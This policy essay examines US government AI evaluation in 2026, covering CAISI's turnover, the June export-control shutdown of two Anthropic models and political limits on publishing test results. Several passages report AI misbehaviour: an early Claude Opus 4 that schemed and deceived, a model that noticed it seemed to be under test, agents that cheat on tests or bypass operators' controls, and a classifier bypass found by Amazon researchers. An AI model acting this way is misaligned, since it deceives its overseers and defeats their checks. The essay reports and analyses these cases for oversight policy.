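Some commentary from February treated the planned layoffs as certain. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, argued that they would leave the institute short-handed and deter experts who were considering government work. He treated the nearly 500 people as AI experts, although many of them worked on chip subsidies. His point about recruitment may still hold, because the threat of dismissal can lead staff to look for other jobs and can deter applicants, who aren't counted as departures. The Associated Press reports departures from the centre but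 doesn't say how many people left or how many of them were technical staff.

Some evidence points to continuity at the institute. In 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He still held that post in the summer of 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing was continuing as before.

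The centre's output supports them. According to NIST, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the same month Burns joined and left. It later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released on 16 June. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that, during a dispute that summer over export controls on Anthropic's new models, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in repeating this verdict, but inventing the tests would have been risky.

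None of this shows how good the testing was. Transformer noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with their mid-2026 models, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The difference in size is a more likely explanation than CAISI's loss of directors. UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and it had also changed leaders, taking on an interim director from the British intelligence agency GCHQ in September 2025. Outsiders have had even less evidence to judge by since June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

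Losing its leaders may have reduced CAISI's influence more than its knowledge. CAISI had tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government decided to block them, and officials had briefed Fall on that model's capabilities, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision. Fall had been director for only a couple of months. A longer-serving director might have had more allies in the White House, though one with Burns's background might have had fewer.

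A new director also has to learn how a developer makes decisions and how it is likely to react to advice, which comes from dealing with the same people repeatedly. Raman has to learn this while running all of NIST.

### What turnover does to experience

CAISI's staff turnover rate is not public, but a simple calculation shows how turnover would affect staff experience. Suppose an office keeps 100 staff by replacing everyone who leaves, and everyone is equally likely to leave. If 15% leave each year, 85 of today's staff will remain after one year, and 85% of those, or about 72, after two. The share of staff with at least two years' service is therefore (1 − turnover)², which is 36% at 40% turnover.

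| Staff turnover per year | At least two years' service | At least three years' service | Chance that at least one of three testers is still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 72% | 61% | 98% |
| 25% | 56% | 42% | 92% |
| 40% | 36% | 22% | 74% |

The last column assumes that three people ran a test together and that each leaves or stays independently of the others. Even at 40% turnover, the office will probably still have someone who remembers what happened. If one person had run the test alone, the chance would be only 36%. An office that can't slow its departures can therefore preserve some of its knowledge by putting more people on each important test, though it will then run fewer tests. This helps less if colleagues tend to leave together, for instance to start a company.

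The formula treats all staff as equally likely to leave, but in most workplaces recent recruits are more likely to leave than veterans. Suppose 60 of an office's 100 staff never leave and the other 40 posts are refilled every year. Turnover is still 40%, but 60% of staff have long service, not the 36% the formula gives. A growing office can also have few experienced people without losing anyone, because most of its staff have just arrived.

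Length of service is a rough measure of understanding. Dismissing the newest staff raises the average, so NIST's February plan would have improved this statistic while removing some of the people it had just hired to test AI. The formula also counts every departure equally. Losing the only person who knows how a developer's monitoring system works could do more damage than losing five people who write similar reports.

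### Evidence from banks, schools and farm research

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses a natural experiment in which an overseer lost staff. Regional offices supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. In 1983 one office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and only 11 of the 48 people in its supervision department went with it.

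After the move, the lenders faced the same rules, but far fewer people who knew their books were checking them. They grew faster and made riskier loans than similar lenders in regions that kept their examiners, and their failures later proved costly.

This study is probably the best evidence that firms behave differently when their overseer loses staff, but it has two important limits. Texas went through an oil boom and then a bust in the same decade, so the result depends on how well the comparison accounts for the local economy. The study also can't separate the effect of lost knowledge from that of lost labour. The number of examinations in the region fell by about a third, and lenders may have taken more risk because they expected fewer visits, not because the new examiners understood less. If the overseer had replaced all its examiners with novices who did as many examinations, the effect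 might have been smaller.

The staff changes in a study of Brazilian schools resemble the removal of Burns more closely, because they were political. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because the elections were close, the two groups should have been alike on average except for who won.

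In towns where a new party took over, town-run schools became about 28 percentage points more likely to get a new head, and their pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, scores did not fall at schools the mayor didn't control, which suggests that the cause was something the new administration did to its own schools.

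The effect on test scores is small, and it may not come from lost experience. A new mayor might choose school heads for their loyalty, in which case the replacements would be worse even if every outgoing head had left detailed notes. The study is therefore better evidence about letting politicians replace staff at will than about turnover in general. It also measured a service that pupils receive every day, whereas an AI testing centre with a good technical team could probably run for a few months without a director before anyone outside noticed.

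In 2019 the US Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City: the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. Because it awards grants, the institute resembles an AI safety funder more than the other bodies here do. By July, 145 of the 395 employees told to move had agreed to go.

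The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the move in 2022. At first, the research service published fewer reports and the grant agency took longer to process grants. About two years after the move, both agencies had largely recovered in size and output, but most of their staff were new and had less experience there than the people they replaced. The auditors had no comparison group, so some of the early fall in output might have happened without the move.

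Output has recovered, which is encouraging, but a count of finished work can hide a loss of understanding. A new grant officer can learn to send out money on time within months, but learning which laboratory always promises too much takes longer. If she gets this wrong, the wasted grant still counts as output. Similarly, CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and GLM show that it had enough people to run tests, but not whether those people would have noticed that a developer had quietly changed its method since the last round.

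In all three cases many people left at once. This is worse than losing the same number gradually, because nobody remains to train newcomers. So far the public record shows no loss of technical staff on that scale at the US centre.

### When newcomers know more

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, deliberately limits how long its experts stay. Its programme managers, who choose the projects and direct the money, usually serve for three to five years. DARPA hires them from universities, companies and other parts of government, so they arrive knowing what researchers in their field are working on. The fixed term also gives them a reason to work quickly.

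Planned and unplanned departures have different effects even when the turnover rate is the same. If every manager serves exactly four years and start dates are spread evenly, a quarter leave each year and half have at least two years' service. If the same proportion left each year at random, slightly more (56%) would have at least two years' service, but 44% of recruits would leave before their second anniversary, just as they were becoming useful. None would under fixed terms. With fixed terms, the agency also knows years in advance who is leaving and when, so it can arrange a handover.

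However, DARPA has permanent administrative and legal staff, and long-serving contractors give technical support to one manager after another, so a new manager doesn't have to work out alone how the agency runs. DARPA's record is impressive and includes the network that grew into the internet, but its success may come from its budget or its freedom to take risks rather than from regularly replacing its managers. Nobody has compared it with an otherwise identical agency whose managers stay for decades.

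Its method suits funders better than evaluators, because a new programme manager can close old projects and start others that fit what she knows, but a new evaluator must assess the same few developers as her predecessor. She can judge their latest models properly only if she knows what happened with the earlier ones.

There is some causal evidence that newcomers bring ideas that established experts lack. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined life-science fields after an eminent scientist died early. The scientist's former collaborators published much less in the field, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be widely cited. Government testers don't dominate a field as these scientists did, so an evaluator would probably benefit less from losing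 a senior person, but a senior tester who insists on an outdated method could still keep new ideas out of her own office.

Whether a replacement knows more than the person who left depends on which knowledge the job requires. Technical methods in AI go out of date quickly. Someone who learned to test models in 2023 mostly learned to ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers. By 2026 evaluators also had to watch agents that work for hours, message each other and sometimes cheat on the tests, a problem CAISI's research blog discusses. A recruit who left a frontier developer last month may understand these agents better than anyone at the centre.

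Knowledge of how a company behaves usually lasts longer than knowledge of its models. If a developer described a failed test as a glitch in 2024, remembering that will help an evaluator interpret its excuses in 2026, even though the model is obsolete. A newcomer can read about the episode if someone wrote it down, but won't know to look for it. Staff who used to work for a developer bring this kind of knowledge with them, but only about that company, and it becomes less reliable each time the company reorganises.

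Existing evaluators can also learn new methods if their office gives them time. Retraining them keeps their knowledge of the developers, which the office would lose by replacing them. Turnover makes more sense when the techniques are so new that only people inside the companies know them, or when existing staff refuse to change. An overseer could then hire a few technical experts on fixed terms to work alongside permanent staff who follow one developer for years. Each expert's successor could start before the term ends and help test that developer's next model while the person who ran the last test can still answer questions.

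## Does pressure to act quickly lead to worse decisions?

Even experienced staff can misjudge a model if they have only hours to decide. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models the day after it received a warning about them, and then took 18 days to lift the restrictions. The public record shows that officials had no agreed method for judging the warning and no set way to end the restrictions, but it isn't enough to establish whether the government was wrong to act so fast. Studies of drug reviewers and patent examiners give better evidence about haste, and most of it suggests that people miss more problems when they have less time.

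### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

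The government knew the release was coming, but it is unclear to what extent it had agreed. A source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice several times and the government hadn't objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

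Outsiders had also tried to break the safeguards before the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours on this work between them. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. At launch, however, Anthropic had acknowledged that UK AISI made progress towards one in "a brief initial testing window", but it didn't repeat this in its statement of 12 June.

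Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

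The warning came on Thursday 11 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

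On the same day, officials may have heard a more alarming claim, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems during an authorised exercise. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him this. No government agency has confirmed the claim. If it is true, it explains why officials were so worried about the underlying model, but it doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

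The administration and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had denied that the flaw was a serious risk and refused to fix it. Anthropic's side says that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving any details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat, that executives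 were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick gave no reasons, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and applied the order "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Officials had asked for a shutdown that afternoon, so they probably expected this.

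### What had officials checked?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies, which he said a letter of this type didn't need.

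CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, apparently with little effect on the decision. Nothing public shows that it had examined Amazon's finding by the time Lutnick sent the letter. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic three days after the order, according to Transformer. CAISI tested Anthropic's improved safeguards later that month.

Officials could have checked Anthropic's main argument, which was that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including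 Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Officials heard a version of this argument on the Friday, but from the company that stood to lose most. Some officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked Fable 5's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. CAISI's technical staff could presumably have run the comparison with weaker models without relying on Anthropic or an expert it had chosen.

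The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and went only to vetted users. Semafor links the order to fears about Chinese access. Officials therefore seem to have had at least two worries, and better classifiers could address only one of them. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic had to find out in meetings how to get the models back.

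The legal basis was also unclear. Officials used the quickest tool they had, which was designed for another purpose. Commerce relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Mayer Brown (2026). In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice required to use that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

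On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick said that his department had spent the past two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Much of the analysis seems to have come after the decision to impose the controls.

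The suspension did produce some improvements. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing and staff to work alongside the evaluators. Anthropic might have agreed to all this without a shutdown, but the threat of another one probably makes it more likely to keep its promises.

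### When acting first makes sense

An overseer that waits for proof can leave people exposed to a real danger. As an invented example, suppose an official hears of a flaw in a model and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is serious. A serious flaw does 10 units of harm each day it stays open, suspending the model does 2 units of harm a day through lost use, and testing whether the flaw is serious takes three days.

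- If the official suspends the model and then tests it, the cost is 3 × 2 = 6.
- If the official leaves the model available during the test, the expected cost is 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9.

If the flaw is serious, the model will be offline either way until the company fixes it, so the later downtime doesn't affect the choice. The official should suspend the model first, even though the flaw is probably harmless.

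This assumes that a needless suspension ends as soon as the test does. If it lasts 18 days, as the June controls did, the 70% chance that the flaw is harmless raises the expected loss from suspending first to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 36 = 27, three times the expected loss from waiting.

| Length of a needless suspension | Expected cost of suspending first | Expected cost of waiting | Suspending first is better if the chance of a serious flaw is above |
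|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 | 9 | 20% |
| 5 days | 8.8 | 9 | 29% |
| 10 days | 15.8 | 9 | 45% |
| 18 days | 27 | 9 | 60% |

Acting before understanding can therefore be right if the overseer can quickly undo the action. With these numbers, an early suspension is worth the risk only if the overseer would lift it within about five days if it proved needless.

A few hours of checking can also change the answer. If the official learns that weaker models can do the same thing, the chance that the flaw is serious might fall from 30% to 10%. The expected loss from waiting would then be 3, less than the loss from even a three-day suspension.

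A partial restriction may be better still. Suppose the company can block only hacking-related requests, losing 0.5 a day and preventing 80% of the harm. Over three days, the loss is 1.5 from the restriction plus 1.8 from the remaining harm, or 3.3 in total. Even if officials forget to lift the restriction for 18 days when the flaw is harmless, the total is about 8.6, still slightly less than the loss from waiting. Fable 5 could already pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have been able to do this for all cybersecurity questions while CAISI tested the flaw. It isn't publicly known whether anyone proposed this on 12 June.

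The model's main weakness is that it assumes harm builds up at a steady daily rate, when a single attack on a power grid could do more damage than months of lost use. If a serious flaw caused 100 units of harm a day, waiting would cause 90, and suspending first would be right even if the suspension took 18 days to undo. Officials who believed that Mythos had broken into the NSA's systems in hours may have had numbers like these in mind. Long suspensions also discourage companies from reporting the next flaw.

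### How long evaluators get before a release

Officials would face fewer emergencies like this if evaluators could find serious flaws before a release. No general rule sets how much time evaluators get, and companies and evaluators often describe that time vaguely.

Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas testers had six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published that month, said that METR had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. METR expected that the model would have performed better with more effort from the testers. Short tests therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, which could lead evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities.

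Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would normally behave. Apollo decided that it would learn much more only from substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long. A late or missing verdict is more useful than a confident one based on two weeks of doubtful tests, but Apollo's decision didn't delay the release.

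The version that evaluators test may also differ from the one the public gets. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. Developers often improve a model in the last weeks before release, and they should, but every change makes the earlier tests a little less relevant.

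Companies often report testing in total hours, which can make it sound longer than it was. Anthropic's public competition to break Fable 5's safeguards totalled over 1,000 hours. That could mean one person working for six months or 25 people working for a week. The 25 people can try more ideas at once, but they have much less time to notice something odd, think about it and design a new experiment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that a few extra days can make a big difference.

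President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Companies could offer much less than 30 days. A month would be generous by recent standards if evaluators got the final model and its safeguards on the first day, but it would be rather short if they had to spend half of it asking for logs.

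Evaluators need less time if they already know the system. CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found vulnerabilities before and after the release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Ongoing access like this spreads the work over months, so the last few days before a launch matter less.

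### What deadlines did to drug and patent reviews

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that it uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide on most applications by a fixed date. It can meet that deadline without approving the drug.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the last weeks before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very imprecise. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to almost 28.

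In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff wrote that the dataset contained errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant once they used the agency's own records. With so few withdrawals, moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other political scientists used a richer dataset and again found that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's expert committees suggested this was because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. The second study makes the original finding more believable but doesn't independently confirm it, because Carpenter led both.

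Hard cases could produce the same pattern without haste, because reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and are still debating the doubtful ones when the deadline approaches. Drugs approved after the deadline are a better comparison, since they were presumably at least as difficult to judge. If drugs approved just before the deadline turn out worse than those approved after it, the deadline is a likely cause.

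The deadlines may have been worth having even if they caused mistakes, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs could have taken at most about 56,000. Delay can do harm in AI too. While Mythos 5 was offline, the organisations that had used it to repair their software could no longer do so. But nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI models, and a drug's harm stops spreading when doctors stop prescribing it, whereas a model that people have already downloaded can keep causing harm after its developer withdraws it.

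Patent examiners provide a cleaner test of the effect of time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that the US patent office gives examiners less time per application each time they are promoted. An examiner at the top of the scale gets roughly half as long as one near the bottom. The average application gets only about 19 hours.

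The study followed the same examiners through their promotions, so its results don't reflect differences between naturally strict and naturally lenient people. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, made fewer objections and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality. Greater experience is unlikely to explain these changes, because experience builds up gradually, while the examiners' behaviour changed when promotion suddenly reduced their allotted time.

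The reason patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time probably applies to AI evaluators too, although the jobs differ. American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner shows why not, so an examiner in a hurry finds it easier to say yes. A developer can likewise release its model unless someone finds a problem, so a hurried evaluator who finds nothing in effect approves the release. In June, officials under pressure may have made the opposite mistake. They were responding to an alarm, and blocking the models was easier to defend than leaving them available. Haste pushes overseers towards whichever decision requires the least explanation, whether that decision is lenient or strict.

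### Designing a better deadline

A deadline can do less damage if the clock stops whenever the evaluator is waiting for the company. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new drug, but days that the company spends answering its questions don't count. For an AI model, the clock could start when the evaluator has the final version, its safeguards and the relevant logs, and restart if the developer makes a major change. Companies would then have a reason to provide what the evaluator needs promptly. The evaluator could abuse the rule by asking for trivial documents whenever it fell behind, so the law would have to limit the number of pauses or let someone else review them.

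Another reason emergency orders need a time limit is that officials may not get round to ending them. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Lutnick's order had no end date, so Anthropic had to persuade the government to act. If the order had been set to expire after five days unless CAISI reported in writing that the flaw was serious, the government would have had to justify keeping it. Officials can still renew such orders out of habit, so each renewal should require new evidence. Five days may also be too short for a difficult test.

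Some of the work can happen before an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have asked CAISI for a score on 12 June. They might still have suspended the models, because they would still have had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The companies would also benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so the government would need to test it on old cases before relying on it. An agreed procedure should also name who receives warnings. Jassy's warning reached the Treasury Secretary through a chance remark, and the government's own testers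 had only a small part in what followed.

The hardest rule to write is the one for when the evaluator is late. One US proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI hadn't finished testing it. This protects companies if the office is slow, understaffed, or delaying a model for political reasons. But the tests would then give the least protection when they matter most, such as when three developers submit models in the same month or when a model is so strange that the usual tests don't work. CAISI had only about $15 million in funding for 2026, according to Transformer, so it could easily be late through no fault of its own. A developer that expects bad results would also gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly.

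American drug law once had a similar rule. From 1938 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the agency gave an application for a sedative, thalidomide, to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who had just joined. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company pressed her to approve the drug, but she declared the application incomplete several more times. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress changed the law that year, and a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

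Kelsey's case shows that automatic release can work if the evaluator is allowed to pause the deadline, but success in that case depended on one stubborn reviewer. If every model were blocked until CAISI finished, CAISI would lose little by being slow, while each week's delay could hurt the developer and its customers. As a compromise, when a test is overdue, the developer could release the model only to vetted users for a fixed number of extra weeks, through a service that it can monitor and switch off. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6 in June, when it limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers". Under a fixed rule, the vetting criteria could be public and the same for every company.

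## Do political and industry pressures change what government evaluators and regulators find or say?

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though the centre kept testing them in private. Politics clearly changed what a government evaluator said in public. There is no comparable evidence that pressure has changed what CAISI's testers conclude, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had. Studies of longer-established oversight bodies show that officials' judgements can be affected by who employs them and by their career hopes, though the hope of a job in industry seems to make some officials more lenient and others tougher.

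### Skipped tests, softened verdicts and withheld reports

Suppose a government tester is evaluating a new model that can help people make chemical weapons. If her minister has decided that chemistry isn't a priority, she may never run the test that would reveal this. If she depends on the company's goodwill, she may run the test but call a worrying result inconclusive. And if she reports plainly that the model is dangerous, the minister may keep her report secret. In all three cases, the public doesn't learn about the danger. The government can still act on a secret report, but if the test is skipped or the result understated, the government doesn't learn about the danger either.

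Withheld reports are the easiest for outsiders to spot, because a body that used to publish stops publishing. Outsiders can notice a skipped test if the body publishes its plans. They usually can't detect a softened verdict unless someone else tests the same model and reaches a different conclusion.

In 2025 the US government dropped "safety" from its centre's name and changed what it told the centre to look for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Testers who look only for demonstrable risks may miss dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. Earlier instructions had prioritised reducing "ideological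 bias" in models, according to a Wired report summarised in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

In practice the change may have been small. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged at the time that the centre's main role was more or less the same. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre and two security agencies issued in the autumn of 2026 for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. In 2025 a strict reading of Lutnick's wording might have excluded this risk, but agents had demonstrated it by attacking real companies by the time the guidance appeared.

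### How the centre's reports stopped

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test new models before release. The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later said that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI. The Journal's sources also said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order.

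That sounded temporary, but five months later the Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That description is slightly too broad, because the centre still publishes its methods. In late November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know.) NIST has also said that the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. The centre therefore seems to have stopped publishing only its verdicts on particular models, perhaps with exceptions.

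Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He also praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, citing two assessments of DeepSeek's models. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published detailed reports on their pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the centre was already publishing little about American models before June, so the public may have lost less information about them than the word "halt" suggests.

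Some secrecy can be justified, because a full account of how to make a model attack a power station would also help attackers. Under the executive order of 2 June, security agencies measure models' hacking skills in a classified process, and Budd notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. But testers can publish results without revealing their methods, for instance how often a model's safeguards failed and whether the developer has fixed them.

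The secrecy also covers the rules for testing, which is much harder to justify than hiding a list of ways to break a model. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't released it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Five Democratic senators had already complained about a "black-box" process that could push customers towards Chinese models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In September the government reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for key documents about the framework, but Cairncross's office later refused to release them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

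The Journal's sources linked the halt to security officials who wanted more control over testing, not to the AI industry. OpenAI had argued for preserving the centre's power and giving it more resources. It may value good testing. It may also prefer being tested by a familiar evaluator that can't block a release, rather than by an intelligence agency that might persuade the president to block one.

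### Should testers report to the White House?

According to Reuters, a White House official justified the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News object to the informal reporting line that reportedly already exists, because they fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others reply that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

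The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June supports the second view, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. According to Transformer, the president's chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary pressed Commerce to restore access, while another White House official pushed for terms that suited industry better. An independent report is of little use if no decision-maker reads it, but a tester who worked near these officials could have corrected a technical mistake within hours.

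A tester who works near them would also quickly learn which findings annoy them. She might write "concerning" instead of "dangerous" to avoid an argument, without anyone ordering her to change the report. Cairncross, whose office withheld the framework documents, would be one of the three officials' new superiors, so the move could also make the centre's work harder for outsiders to see.

If the optimists are right, the government is likely to start using the centre's tests in its decisions, and the centre's budget is likely to grow. In November its regular funding was still $10 million a year.

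### The Super Intelligence Force

A political body with a much wider remit is now above the testing centre. President Trump, who has told the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

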